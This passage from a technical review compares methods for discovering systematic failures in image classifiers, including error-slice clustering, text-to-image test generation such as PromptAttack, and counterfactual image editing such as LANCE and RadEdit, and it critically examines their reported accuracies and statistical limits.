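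| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 (Domino) | 0.66 | 0.53 (Domino) |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 (Domino) | 0.86 | 0.72 (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.50 (HiBug2) | 0.95 | 0.56 (HiBug2) |

Part of this lead comes from clustering only the mistakes. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, the two failing groups make up 1.3% of the images but about 40% of the model's mistakes, so they are much harder to find by clustering all the images. But when a method clusters only mistakes, every slice has an error rate of 100%, and that rate doesn't show how often the model fails on the whole group.

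Spotlight never scored above 0.13 in this comparison, but it had little chance to do well. Konforti and colleagues used an automatic rule to choose the number of slices, which gave Spotlight only two or three per dataset, while d'Eon and colleagues had looked at five.

The concept labels are the main burden. The Waterbirds model used 116 concepts for each of 4,795 training images, or about 556,000 labels. Most came from an existing bird collection, but creating them from scratch at 10 seconds each would take about 1,500 hours. Training also took 400 passes through the data, compared with 25 for an ordinary network. If the labels don't include a concept such as "chest drain", CB-SLICE can't identify it as the cause.

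### How close the explanations come to the cause

An explanation from the tested model can add information to one from a second model, as Konforti and colleagues' examples show. Domino's description step attributed the errors in one slice of misclassified landbirds to watery backgrounds. CB-SLICE's keywords included "medium size", which the model had predicted wrongly, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The background can't be the whole explanation, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. A developer could correct the size prediction by hand and check whether the model then classifies the bird correctly. A caption from CLIP doesn't allow this test.

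But this explains the concept bottleneck model, which may not be the one that people use. Konforti and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same datasets, and the two kinds of model failed at very different rates:

| Group | Ordinary network: accuracy | Concept bottleneck model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83.2% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0% | 63.6% |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0% | 38.0% |
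| Dogs indoors | 76.0% | 42.0% |
| Blond men | 95.6% | 69.8% |

The concept bottleneck model was wrong about outdoor cats almost twice as often as the ordinary network. If a developer builds a bottleneck model only to debug an ordinary network, some of the mistakes it explains will be its own, not the network's. Methods that use internal concepts can also still depend on a second model. CLIP supplied the concept labels for the cats and dogs, so any bias in CLIP could affect the explanations.

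A more practical test of an explanation is whether it leads to a successful repair. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to find slices where a classifier made errors, without access to its internals, then added matching training images. This raised a chest X-ray classifier's accuracy on the worst group from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% when they added the same number of random images. For the hair-colour classifier, it rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% for random images.

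Sohoni and colleagues retrained their models to do better on the worst cluster. When the clusters came from the classifier's own activations, hair-colour accuracy on the worst group rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. It reached 87.3% when they came from another model's embedding, close to the 89.3% achieved with the true group labels. On their other datasets, however, the classifier's own activations led to better repairs.

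These repairs needed only a good enough description of the group or a good enough cluster. Internal access is more valuable when several causes could explain the same group's errors and would need different repairs, as with the landbirds. Konforti and colleagues illustrate this with examples, but they don't test whether their explanations lead to better repairs than Domino's.

### Auditors, buyers and developers

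All of these methods need labelled test images. The table shows what else a user must have.

| Method | Outputs only | Outputs and weights | Weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | yes | yes | yes |
| Spotlight, PlaneSpot, GEORGE's clustering | with a borrowed embedding | yes | yes |
| LADDER | no | yes | yes |
| InfEmbed | no | no | yes |
| FACTS | no | no | yes |
| CB-SLICE | no | no | yes, with concept labels |

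An outside auditor can often use only the methods in the first column. The black-box limits that Charnock and colleagues reported in 2026 concern general-purpose models. The vendor of an X-ray classifier might allow more access, but an auditor can't count on it.

Several methods can still be used with black-box access. Yu and colleagues ran Spotlight and PlaneSpot on CLIP embeddings, so neither strictly requires the classifier's activations. Both scored low in that comparison, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform with the activations they were designed for. Both also use the classifier's probabilities, so they would have less information if a product returned only a label.

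An auditor could also ask for partial access. To run Spotlight on a ResNet-18, the auditor would need only 512 numbers for each test image beyond the model's outputs, and would not need the weights or training data. The auditor would have to trust that the vendor's numbers were genuine.

The buyer of a commercial model is usually in a similar position to the auditor, but has the advantage of its own data. A hospital, for example, has X-rays from its own machines and patients, which may include groups that the vendor's test set lacks. The best time for a buyer to ask for activations, or for the results of a search on the training data, is before signing the contract.

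Outsiders can do more with public models. d'Eon and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both studied a public, pretrained ImageNet classifier, and Wang and colleagues could also use the training data because ImageNet is available to researchers. Often only the weights are public. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can study CLIP's activations but can't trace its mistakes to the original training images.

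Someone with the training data but not the weights could still run FACTS, or CB-SLICE if they also have concept labels, by training a stand-in model. They could then use black-box access to the original model to check whether it fails on the same groups.

A developer can use every method in the table, and the fastest, such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot, take minutes. But even with full access, a developer can't find errors that don't appear in the test set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this as a major limitation of InfEmbed.

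## Test images generated from text

A text-to-image model can generate the rare cases that a test set lacks. It learns from captioned pictures, and most versions start with random noise and remove it step by step until the result matches a written description, called a prompt. A developer can describe a very rare group and generate 50 pictures of it, instead of labelling 500,000 images to find 50. The pictures need no separate labelling because the prompt names the class, and testing a classifier on them requires only black-box access.

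Searching for errors with images generated from text works only if each image shows the requested class in the requested condition and looks enough like a photograph for the classifier to respond to it as it would to a photograph. Otherwise the search may report faults the classifier doesn't have or miss real ones.

### Starting from the mistakes

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, search without any list of conditions:

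1. Generate images of a class from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
2. Group the mistakes by the classifier's wrong answer and by visual similarity. This step is optional.
3. Have a captioning model describe the mistakes, for instance as a fly on a yellow flower against a green background.
4. Generate new images from each caption and compare the error rate with the one from step 1.
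5. Test the sentences of the caption separately and drop adjectives, to find a shorter description that causes as many mistakes.

The classifier tested was ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet model, and the test pictures came from Google's Imagen model. An answer counted as a mistake only if none of the classifier's top three guesses was the right class or a closely related one. The table shows how often the classifier made one particular mistake.

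| Mistake | Condition found | Rate, plain prompt | Rate, with condition | Images generated, plain prompt | Images generated, with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat taken for a snow leopard | green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 9.1 million | 625,000 |
| Fly taken for a bee | on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 1.4 million | 2,800 |
| Crayfish taken for a chain-link fence | in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 4.3 million | 1,200 |

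The classifier mistook flies for bees about 500 times as often when the image included a flower, and crayfish for fences about 3,700 times as often when it included a net. These ratios are a good clue to the cause. The classifier apparently treats a flower as a sign of a bee, and can't tell whether the net or the crayfish is the subject. But the overall error rate rose only from 0.5% to 4.1% for flies and from 0.9% to 6.3% for crayfish, so neither increase would meet a threshold of 10 or 20 percentage points.

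### The cost of waiting for 20 mistakes

The image counts are high because Wiles and colleagues kept generating images until they had 20 examples of the chosen mistake. At a rate of 0.00022%, that takes 20 ÷ 0.0000022, or about 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats, which matches the number they report. Measuring the six rates in the table took about 15.4 million images, 96% of them from the plain prompts.

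*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took about an hour to generate 1,000 images with an older open generator on an A100 data-centre GPU. At that speed, generating the Persian cat images alone would take one GPU more than a year.

Showing that a condition matters takes far fewer images than measuring a tiny baseline rate. The classifier misclassified 20 of the 2,800 images of flies on flowers as bees, while 2,800 images from the plain prompt would contain 0.04 such mistakes on average. In a later test, Wiles and colleagues stopped at 10 mistakes, or at 20,000 images if none had appeared, and the fly and crayfish results were still clear over ten runs. Stopping early works less well for very rare mistakes. Even with a green background, there is about a 53% chance that none of 20,000 Persian cat images would be misclassified as a snow leopard.

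A bigger weakness is that the search can only start from mistakes on images that the generator produces without specific prompting. When Wiles and colleagues prompted the generator for Persian cats walking in the snow, the classifier mistook them for snow leopards five times as often as it did with a green background, and its total error rate reached 8.15%. The automatic search had missed this failure, probably because Imagen rarely puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt specifies snow.

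### Starting from a list of conditions

PromptAttack, by Metzen and colleagues at Bosch, puts conditions that experts have listed in advance into the prompt, so the generator has to attempt every one.

The team compared the two approaches by generating 40,000 pictures of cars with each and measuring how often 100 combinations of colour, background and car type appeared. When the prompt specified the colour, background and car type, every combination made up at least 0.5% of the pictures. An equal split would have given 1% each. With the plain prompt "An image of a car", at least one combination made up less than 0.01%.

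Listing conditions brings back the problem of too many combinations. For minivans, the team chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, with a neutral option in each list. That makes 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 possible prompts. At 16 images each, testing them all would take 299,520 images.

Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, reduces the number of prompts by not testing every full combination of values. PromptAttack requires only that every combination of three values, such as "orange, snowy, forest", appears in at least one prompt. Each prompt has five values, so it covers ten such triples. At least 1,170 prompts are needed, because colour, weather and background alone form 13 × 6 × 15 triples and a prompt can cover only one of them. PromptAttack used 1,230 prompts to generate 19,680 images. At the speed that Xu and colleagues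 report, this would take about 20 hours instead of 12 days.

If a failure depends on three particular values, at least one of the 1,230 prompts will contain them. If it depends on all five, the chance that the test includes the right prompt is only about 7%. Covering every combination of four values would help, but it would take at least 4,680 prompts.

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes testing even fewer combinations, using fractional factorial designs from experimental statistics. Five yes-or-no factors have 32 combinations, but eight well-chosen ones are enough to estimate each factor's individual effect. With only eight, the effect of one factor can't be separated from the joint effect of two others, so the approach suits failures with a single cause. Sarkar's experiments used 400 to 5,000 simple computer-drawn scenes, so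 they don't show how well a handful of realistic pictures would work.

### The orange minivan

PromptAttack's clearest result came from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". VGG16, an older classifier, classified 25% of these minivans as snowplows, and the newer ViT-B/16 did so for 30% (300 of 1,000). ViT-B/16 classified the minivans reliably when Metzen and colleagues changed only one condition at a time. They suggest that snowplows are orange and in snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides the minivan's lack of a front plow.

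The team then used CLIP to search a large public collection of web images for this description and picked out 16 real photos by hand. Each classifier called between six and eight of them snowplows. ConvNeXt-B, the most accurate classifier on the generated pictures, had mislabeled only 1% of those as snowplows, but it mislabeled 6 of the 16 photos. Even allowing for the small sample, its error rate on such photos is probably at least 15%. Testing on generated pictures had identified the right group of images but greatly underestimated this classifier's error rate on it.

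The 16 photos weren't compared with a matching set of ordinary minivan photos from the same collection, so they don't show how much of the error rate comes from the orange paint and the snow.

### Wrong pictures and false alarms

A generated picture can be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects on the measured error rate.

If a generated image doesn't show the class named in its prompt, a correct prediction counts as an error. Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on every group, but 22% of the images for one minivan prompt contain no minivan. If the classifier correctly recognises that those images don't show minivans, its measured error rate for that prompt is about 26%. This is 21 points above the true rate, so an ordinary group looks like a systematic failure.

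Generated pictures that show the class but not the condition hide a real failure, just as wrong attribute labels do. If a model's error rate is 25% in snow and 5% elsewhere, and 40% of the "snow" pictures have no snow, the measured error rate for snow is only 17%.

Wiles and colleagues checked ten Imagen pictures from each of 200 classes. They found that 3.95% didn't show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different family of objects. The second figure is 13 times the total error rate they measured for Persian cats, so Imagen must draw those cats much more reliably than it draws the average class. Even that reliability might not rule out generator errors as the cause of the snow-leopard mistake. The measured rate is about two in a million, and Imagen would explain all of it by drawing a real snow leopard that often.

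Ambiguous words are a common cause of wrong pictures. A "walking stick" can be a cane or an insect, and *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) reports the same problem with prompts that contain only a class name. Giving the generator a real photo of the class along with the name reduces these errors, but the developer needs to have such photos. Adding details to a prompt can also lead to wrong pictures. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a lemon slice on its side, one picture had the lemon but no visible saltshaker.

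Generated images that don't match their prompts can also lead to a wrong description of a real failure. In one PromptAttack group, described as minivans in front of a "lightning house", the images usually showed a brightly lit scene with no lightning. In another, the people meant to be in the background were often missing. Classifiers did make mistakes on these images, but a developer who collected photos of minivans in thunderstorms would not be addressing the actual failure.

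PromptAttack ranks groups by the median over 16 images, so a few incorrectly generated images can't dominate the score. But the median also ignores a minority of real mistakes. If a classifier is wrong on 25% of a group, it will misclassify at least half of 16 images only about 3% of the time. As long as the classifier is confident when it is right, the group's score will usually look normal. The average is better for finding moderate failures, but the images then need to be checked another way.

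Running a second classifier is one easy way to check whether generated images show the intended object. Metzen and colleagues note that ConvNeXt-B recognised almost all of the orange minivans, so the images that VGG16 misclassified probably did show minivans. When both classifiers fail, the image may be wrong or the classifiers may share a weakness, and this check can't show which.

A vision-language model can also filter the images. Xu and colleagues edit existing photos to repair a classifier, instead of generating images from scratch, and use such a model to check whether each result shows the right class and the intended change. The filter takes about ten minutes per 1,000 images, and 70% to 80% pass.

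Filters also make mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 pictures that the automatic checker of GenEval, a widely used benchmark, had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them to be correct. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer checker, but its scores correlated with people's average ratings at only about 0.1. A filter is most likely to reject unusual pictures, and those may be the ones on which the classifier fails. Checking the pictures behind each reported failure by eye, including some that the filter rejected, is therefore worthwhile, and takes only minutes for a few dozen pictures.

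### Groups that a prompt can't reach

Some groups of images are hard to describe in words. In one of Wiles and colleagues' pictures, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence for a reason they could see at once. But the caption mentioned the crayfish's colour and antennae, and new pictures generated from it would not have reproduced the error. Metzen and colleagues give another example, images that share a geometric layout. They suggest giving the generator a sketch of the scene instead of a sentence, but that helps only if the developer already suspects the layout.

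Other groups are easy to name, but the generator draws them badly. Metzen and colleagues ran a second search over age, gender, region, hair and background, looking for people whom a classifier rates as more likely to be apes than humans. Google Photos made a similar error in 2015, when it labelled two Black people as gorillas. One classifier in the search made this error on up to 25% of the generated pictures of older African men with long hair. But the pictures looked much alike and didn't represent the whole group, so the team thinks the real fault affects a narrower group than the prompt describes. A classifier can also do well on all the generated pictures and still fail on many real people, if the generator draws only a few typical members of a group.

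A generator can also produce rare things too often. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9% of the crayfish Imagen generated were. A failure on blue crayfish would therefore be easy to find but would rarely matter in practice. The developer can't tell from generated images how common a group is, and so needs another source for that before deciding what to fix.

A generator may also change more than the prompt asks for. For example, asking for a snowy background may change the light, the season and the type of road. Sarkar simulated this problem with a program in which choosing a rough or sketchy drawing style also changed the size of the object. The analysis then gave style about three times as much influence on the classifier's errors as before, and size about a third as much. Sarkar notes that realistic generators separate such factors less cleanly than programs that draw simple shapes.

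### Newer generators are not always better

To compare settings for PromptAttack, Metzen and colleagues built a benchmark that plants errors in a classifier without any training. They start with a CLIP classifier that compares each image with "an image of a car" and "an image of a truck". They then add phrases describing one group, such as a red car, a forest background and a van, and change the decision rule so that cars matching all the phrases are likely to be classified as trucks. PromptAttack ranks 100 groups, and its score is the planted group's position in the ranking.

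Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open generator, did much better on this benchmark than two newer 2.x versions. In the newer versions' pictures, the car's colour often spread to the background, and parts of the car came out white. Picture quality mattered less. PromptAttack still worked well when the team cut the number of noise-removal steps to five, which made the pictures visibly worse. A developer choosing a generator should therefore test how well it follows prompts rather than rely on its version number or picture quality. The benchmark provides no evidence about photographs, because all of its images are generated.

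Generators have since improved a lot, at least on ordinary requests. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, which tests simple requests such as the number and colour of objects, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. They therefore wrote 801 much harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. The best text-to-image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met all the requirements on only 23.9% of the tasks scored, and on 27.8% of those that contradict common sense. FLUX.2 dev, an open model that a developer could run without paying for each picture, scored 3.5% overall.

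Most searches for classifier errors don't need prompts that hard. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used descriptions of real photos, which are closer to what a search would ask for. On the 48 hardest of about 7,000 descriptions, Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and the commercial FLUX.2 82.3, while two other systems scored about 65. The top two lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes.

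An image that gets the main object wrong is useless for testing a classifier, even if every other detail is right, and a partial score can hide this error. One prompt asked for a mailbox shaped like a car. FLUX.2 drew the right colour, sign, wheels and snow and scored 50, but the mailbox didn't look like a car.

Rewording the prompt can help. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when Hu and colleagues had a language model rewrite their prompts first. A developer can try this easily, but should check that the new wording doesn't add conditions that weren't in the original prompt.

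### Whether the failures recur in real photos

Wiles and colleagues repeated their fly and crayfish tests with another generator, DALL·E 2. The classifier mistook none of the 30 flies generated from the plain prompt for bees, but it mistook nine of the 30 flies generated on flowers. The effect was in the same direction as with Imagen, but the 30% error rate was about fifty times the 0.58% in a comparable test with Imagen's pictures. An error rate on generated images therefore depends heavily on the generator.

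They then tested 30 photos from each of four Google image searches. The number of flies misclassified as bees rose from zero to two when they added "on flower" to the search, and the number of crayfish misclassified as chain-link fences rose from zero to four when they added "in net". Differences this large would occur by chance about 25% and 6% of the time, respectively, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

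A larger check covered 36 other mistakes the method had found, using up to 100 photos per search and five copies of ResNet-50. Six of them appeared in the photos, all more often with the condition than without it. The table shows four of the six.

| Mistake and condition | Generated: plain | Generated: with condition | Photos: plain | Photos: with condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin taken for a hummingbird, when flying | 0.003% | 7.4% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
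| Chameleon taken for an agama, when orange and white and holding a stick | 0.15% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Lighthouse taken for a submarine, when on a small island on the horizon | 0.04% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Lighter taken for a candle, when lit | 5.4% | 41.7% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The other 30 mistakes never appeared in the photos, with or without the condition. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photos to reveal them. That is plausible for the rarer mistakes but not for all 30. The classifier labeled 42% of the generated images of white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, so 100 photos of such boas should have produced dozens of these mistakes. Either the search returned other kinds of boa, or the generator caused most of the failure.

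Later findings are mixed on whether generated images are easier or harder to classify than real ones. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025. Newer generators followed prompts better but tended to produce a narrower range of images, which were increasingly easy for classifiers trained on real photos. Similarly, Wiles and colleagues' classifier got 16% of real Persian cats wrong but only 0.11% of generated ones. Detailed prompts widened the range of images, which favours PromptAttack's approach over plain prompts.

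Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that generated images are least realistic in their fine texture, partly because of the compression that many generators use. When the team trained a classifier on real photos passed through this compression, the classifier's accuracy on fine detail alone fell from 52% to about 38%. Generated images may therefore not reveal a failure that depends on camera noise or a faint line in an X-ray.

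In contrast, *What's in Common?* (2025) found that models comparing objects across several scenes generally did worse on synthetic images than on real ones. The synthetic images included unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control. Test images can therefore make a model look worse than it is if they are strange, or better if they are typical.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), the experimenters deliberately trained a network to be right on generated images and wrong on real ones. Testing it only on generated images would not have revealed the problem. For networks not trained this way, the error on generated images was a rough guide to the error on real ones. However, those networks had also learned from generated images, so the result may not apply to a classifier trained on photos.

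The most direct comparison of synthetic and real images uses computer-rendered scenes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered car interiors in a real vehicle, with a doll in place of a baby, and tested the same model on both versions. The model's results on the two versions agreed 89% of the time. This figure includes cases where the model was right both times, so the share of failures that recurred could be lower. The result may also not carry over to images generated from text, because a text-to-image model may leave out an object, while a renderer places every object where the program specifies.

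Generated images are therefore better for suggesting failures than for measuring them, but a small set of photos can test a suggestion. With 16 photos of the suspected group and a normal error rate of 5%, three mistakes would be statistically significant. If the group's true error rate were 25%, the model would make at least three mistakes 80% of the time. With 40 photos, significance would require at least five mistakes, which the model would make 98% of the time. These figures are for testing a single suggestion, and testing 20 would take more photos of each group.

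An image search can supply real photos of minivans in an afternoon, but there may be none to find for a rare disease or a new camera. In those cases, a good result on generated images is weak evidence that the classifier is safe to use.

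## Counterfactual images that change one feature

If a classifier fails on orange minivans in snowy forests, the cause could be the paint, the snow, the trees or the camera angle. Text-generated images can't easily show which, because they differ from one another in many ways. A developer can instead take one photo, change a single feature and try to keep everything else the same. The edited photo is called a counterfactual image, and it forms a matched pair with the original. If only the background differs and the classifier's prediction changes, the background is the likely cause.

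### What a matched pair adds

Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, explains counterfactual reasoning with a hiring experiment. Faculty members received résumés that were identical except for the name, John or Jennifer, and were significantly more likely to favour John. The name must therefore have caused the preference.

Pairing also makes a small set of images more informative, because an edited photo shares most of the original's difficulties. Suppose a classifier gets 15 of 50 minivan photos wrong, and 22 of 50 after an editor adds snow. With two unrelated sets of photos, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. With pairs, the developer can count how many answers changed in each direction. If eight went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, a split that uneven would happen only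 about 4% of the time if snow made no difference.

Edited photos need no new labels, since a minivan is still a minivan after snow is added. The method also works when the test set contains no snow. But as with pictures generated from text, comparing an original photo with its edited version can't show how common minivans in snow are or whether real snow has the same effect.

The reasoning holds only if nothing else that affects the classifier's output has changed. If the added snow also hides the wheels or brightens the picture, the pair can't show which change was responsible.

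### LANCE

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the editing by working through captions:

1. A captioning model describes the photo, for example as a hockey puck on a wooden table.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, such as "painting" instead of "photo".
3. An image generator redraws the photo to fit the new caption, keeping as much of the original as it can.
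4. The classifier labels both versions.

One filter drops caption edits that are too close in meaning to the class name, because they might change the correct answer. Other filters use CLIP to check that the image changed in the same way as the caption. The final set has 781 edited images, made from 750 photos in 15 ImageNet classes on which classifiers rely heavily on context.

| Classifier | Original photos | Redrawn without an edit | Random word changed | LANCE edits |
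|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The second column of figures is a control, for which the generator redrew each photo without editing it. Accuracy barely changed, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the drops.

Wrong labels might explain much of these drops in accuracy, though. Fifteen outside volunteers rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% no longer show the class, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would lose about four points from the wrong labels alone. That would account for most of ResNet-50's 5.8-point drop and nearly all of ConvNeXt's 4.2-point drop. In one such case, the editor replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a photo labelled "space bar".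 The sample is small, so the true share of wrong labels could be well above or below 5%.

The edited set also has a different mix of classes from the original set, because the filters kept more images of some classes than of others. Comparing each edited image with its own original, instead of comparing the two sets' averages, would avoid this.

Individual findings from LANCE can be more useful than the averages. For example, ResNet-50's confidence that a photo showed a dog sled fell sharply when the editor changed the breed of the dogs. A developer could check for the same drop on real photos of sleds pulled by other breeds.

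### Edits that change more than one thing

Some of LANCE's edits changed more than the caption specified. When the new caption turned a woman into a lifeguard, the generator also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. When the new caption made a woman middle-aged, the generator also changed her clothes, in a photo labelled "miniskirt". These edits are entangled, meaning that one instruction changes several features, because those features went together in the generator's training data. The classifier may have learned the same correlations from its own training data, so entanglement is most likely for the features that a developer most needs to test separately.

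*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023), for example, reports that when a generator trained on several collections of chest X-rays was instructed to remove a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), it could remove the chest drain as well. Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax by looking only for drains. If the edit leaves the drain in place, the classifier still reports a pneumothorax, which exposes its reliance on drains. If the edit removes both, the classifier correctly switches to "no pneumothorax", and the developer wrongly concludes that it recognises the disease.

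RadEdit avoids this by marking two regions of each image with masks. The generator makes the requested change inside the "edit" mask and must leave the area inside the "keep" mask unchanged. It can adjust the rest of the image slightly to avoid a visible seam. When the "keep" mask covered the drain, the edited X-rays revealed that a classifier was detecting drains.

The masks add work, and someone has to suspect that the drain affects the model's predictions before they can use a mask to keep it unchanged. RadEdit also assumes that the two features mostly occupy different parts of the image, an assumption that fails when a drain runs through the collapsed area. LANCE's editing method uses no masks, and when Pérez-García and colleagues tried it on X-rays, it also moved the borders of the lungs.

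Newer editors such as FLUX.2 and Gemini Image keep changes more local, but their edits still need checking. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues used both editors in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) to test whether vision-language models' explanations match what is in the picture. Their program outlines the target object and accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline change and less than 30% of those outside do. It retries each failed edit once, which fixes about 20% of them, and discards the rest.

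This check catches an editor that redraws the whole scene, but the 30% limit is too loose to catch the loss of a small feature. A chest drain covers far less than 30% of an X-ray, so an edit that erased one by accident could still pass. A developer who suspects a particular feature could run a detector for it on both versions of each image.

### Empty plates in the grass

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly an unnoticed change can mislead. A standard ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the images that Stable Diffusion generated of a plate in the grass. Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, but almost all the generated plates were empty, so the low accuracy can't be attributed to the grass alone.

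To get plates like ImageNet's, the team used textual inversion, which creates a new "word" for each class. Without changing the generator, a program adjusts the word's embedding over 3,000 steps, until prompts containing the word produce pictures like the class's training images. The word then works in any prompt, such as "a photo of a [new word] in the grass".

| Generated pictures | Classifier accuracy |
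|---|---|
| Ordinary word "plate", in the grass | 2% |
| Learned word, no setting | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
| Learned word, empty plate | 6% |

Grass lowered accuracy by 15 points, and leaving the plate empty lowered it by 84. The team then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and these photos also pointed to emptiness as the cause.

These images aren't strictly matched pairs, because the generator produces a new image each time. The two sets should be alike only on average, so the comparison needs more images than one between edited photos. The method also needs training images of each class, which an outside auditor may not have.

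CLIP filters the generated pictures by checking each one for the class and the setting. The share that passed was 92.6% with no setting, 80.3% for grass, 48.3% for rain and 29.9% for pictures that also had to include a person. According to crowdworkers, the filtered pictures were more likely to show what the prompt asked for. But when a filter discards 70% of the pictures, the rest may be unusually clear ones. A fifth of ImageNet's own photos would fail the class threshold, so the filter also removes hard but correct images. Accuracy on the remaining pictures may therefore look better than it should.

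### Generators with separate controls

A program that draws scenes from a list of settings can change one setting and leave the others exactly as they were. This makes it possible to vary many features at once and still work out the effect of each. The method by Sarkar mentioned earlier, called SDRS, does this in four steps:

1. List the factors, such as size and position, and generate images that vary them according to a plan.
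2. Measure the classifier's loss on each image.
3. Use analysis of variance to test whether the loss depends on each factor.
4. Diagnose the cause and generate training images to fix it.

For each factor, the analysis sorts the images by that factor's value and calculates

F = variation in loss between the groups ÷ variation in loss within the groups

F is close to 1 when the factor makes no difference. SDRS then identifies a coverage gap if the classifier does much worse on values of the factor that were rare or missing in training. If there is no coverage gap but the loss depends on a factor that should be irrelevant, such as position, SDRS identifies a learned shortcut.

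Sarkar tested this on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, with a classifier that named the shape. The training set was deliberately flawed in two ways. Each shape appeared only at its own horizontal positions, and the shapes appeared in only a few of the 40 possible orientations.

| Factor | F | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | none, because it is the answer |
| Orientation | 45.9 | coverage gap |
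| Size | 5.8 | none given |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | shortcut |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | none given |

SDRS identified both faults, but size and vertical position were also statistically significant. By the method's rule, each should have counted as a coverage gap or a shortcut. A developer who didn't know about the planted faults would have suspected these two features as well, and one of them had a higher F value than the real shortcut.

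Horizontal position has a low F because the analysis tests one factor at a time, while the failure depends on shape and position together. The classifier makes mistakes when a shape is in the wrong place for that shape. The test images were balanced, so every position had about the same mix of right and wrong shapes, and the average loss was similar everywhere. Many spurious correlations also depend on a combination of factors, and Sarkar acknowledges that finding them may require a different analysis and more images.

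The diagnosis helps explain the failure, but in this test using it to choose training images was not the best fix. Training on 3,000 images chosen using the diagnosis raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. With the same number of images drawn at random from the full balanced range, accuracy reached 82.4%, and a second version of balanced sampling, called domain randomization, reached 85.1%. Sarkar treats the two balanced-sampling results as ideal reference points, but anyone with a generator that has separate controls can produce balanced images as easily as images chosen using the diagnosis.

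A large F doesn't necessarily mean a large failure. In a second experiment, on marking the objects in drawn scenes, the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 after the repair. But the model then scored 0.998 out of 1, so the differences in score between camera angles were tiny.

### Whether eight images can test five factors

A plan with eight images for five yes-or-no factors can't separate one factor's effect from the joint effect of two others, so statisticians call it resolution III. Sarkar describes it as resolution IV, which would separate them, but eight images allow that for at most four factors.

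Suppose a classifier fails on every orange minivan in snow and on no other minivan. The plan varies colour, snow and size freely, which takes up all eight combinations. The other two factors, camera angle and time of day, have to follow rules based on the first three. One common rule is to show the rear view whenever the minivan is both orange and in snow, or neither:

| Orange | Snow | Rear view | Images | Mistakes |
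|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 2 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 2 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 0 |

The classifier is wrong on two of the four rear views and none of the others, so the camera angle appears as responsible for the errors as the colour or the snow. A plan with 16 images would separate their effects, and the extra eight add almost no work when a generator can draw thousands. This problem doesn't affect Sarkar's dSprites result, which came from 5,000 balanced images, not the eight-image plan.

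### When one control also moves another

Separate controls help only if each one changes a single feature. In the program mentioned earlier, Sarkar made the "style" control also change the object's size, so rough shapes were 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. The table compares this program with a version whose controls were separate.

| Factor | F, separate controls | F, entangled controls |
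|---|---|---|
| Size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Position | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |

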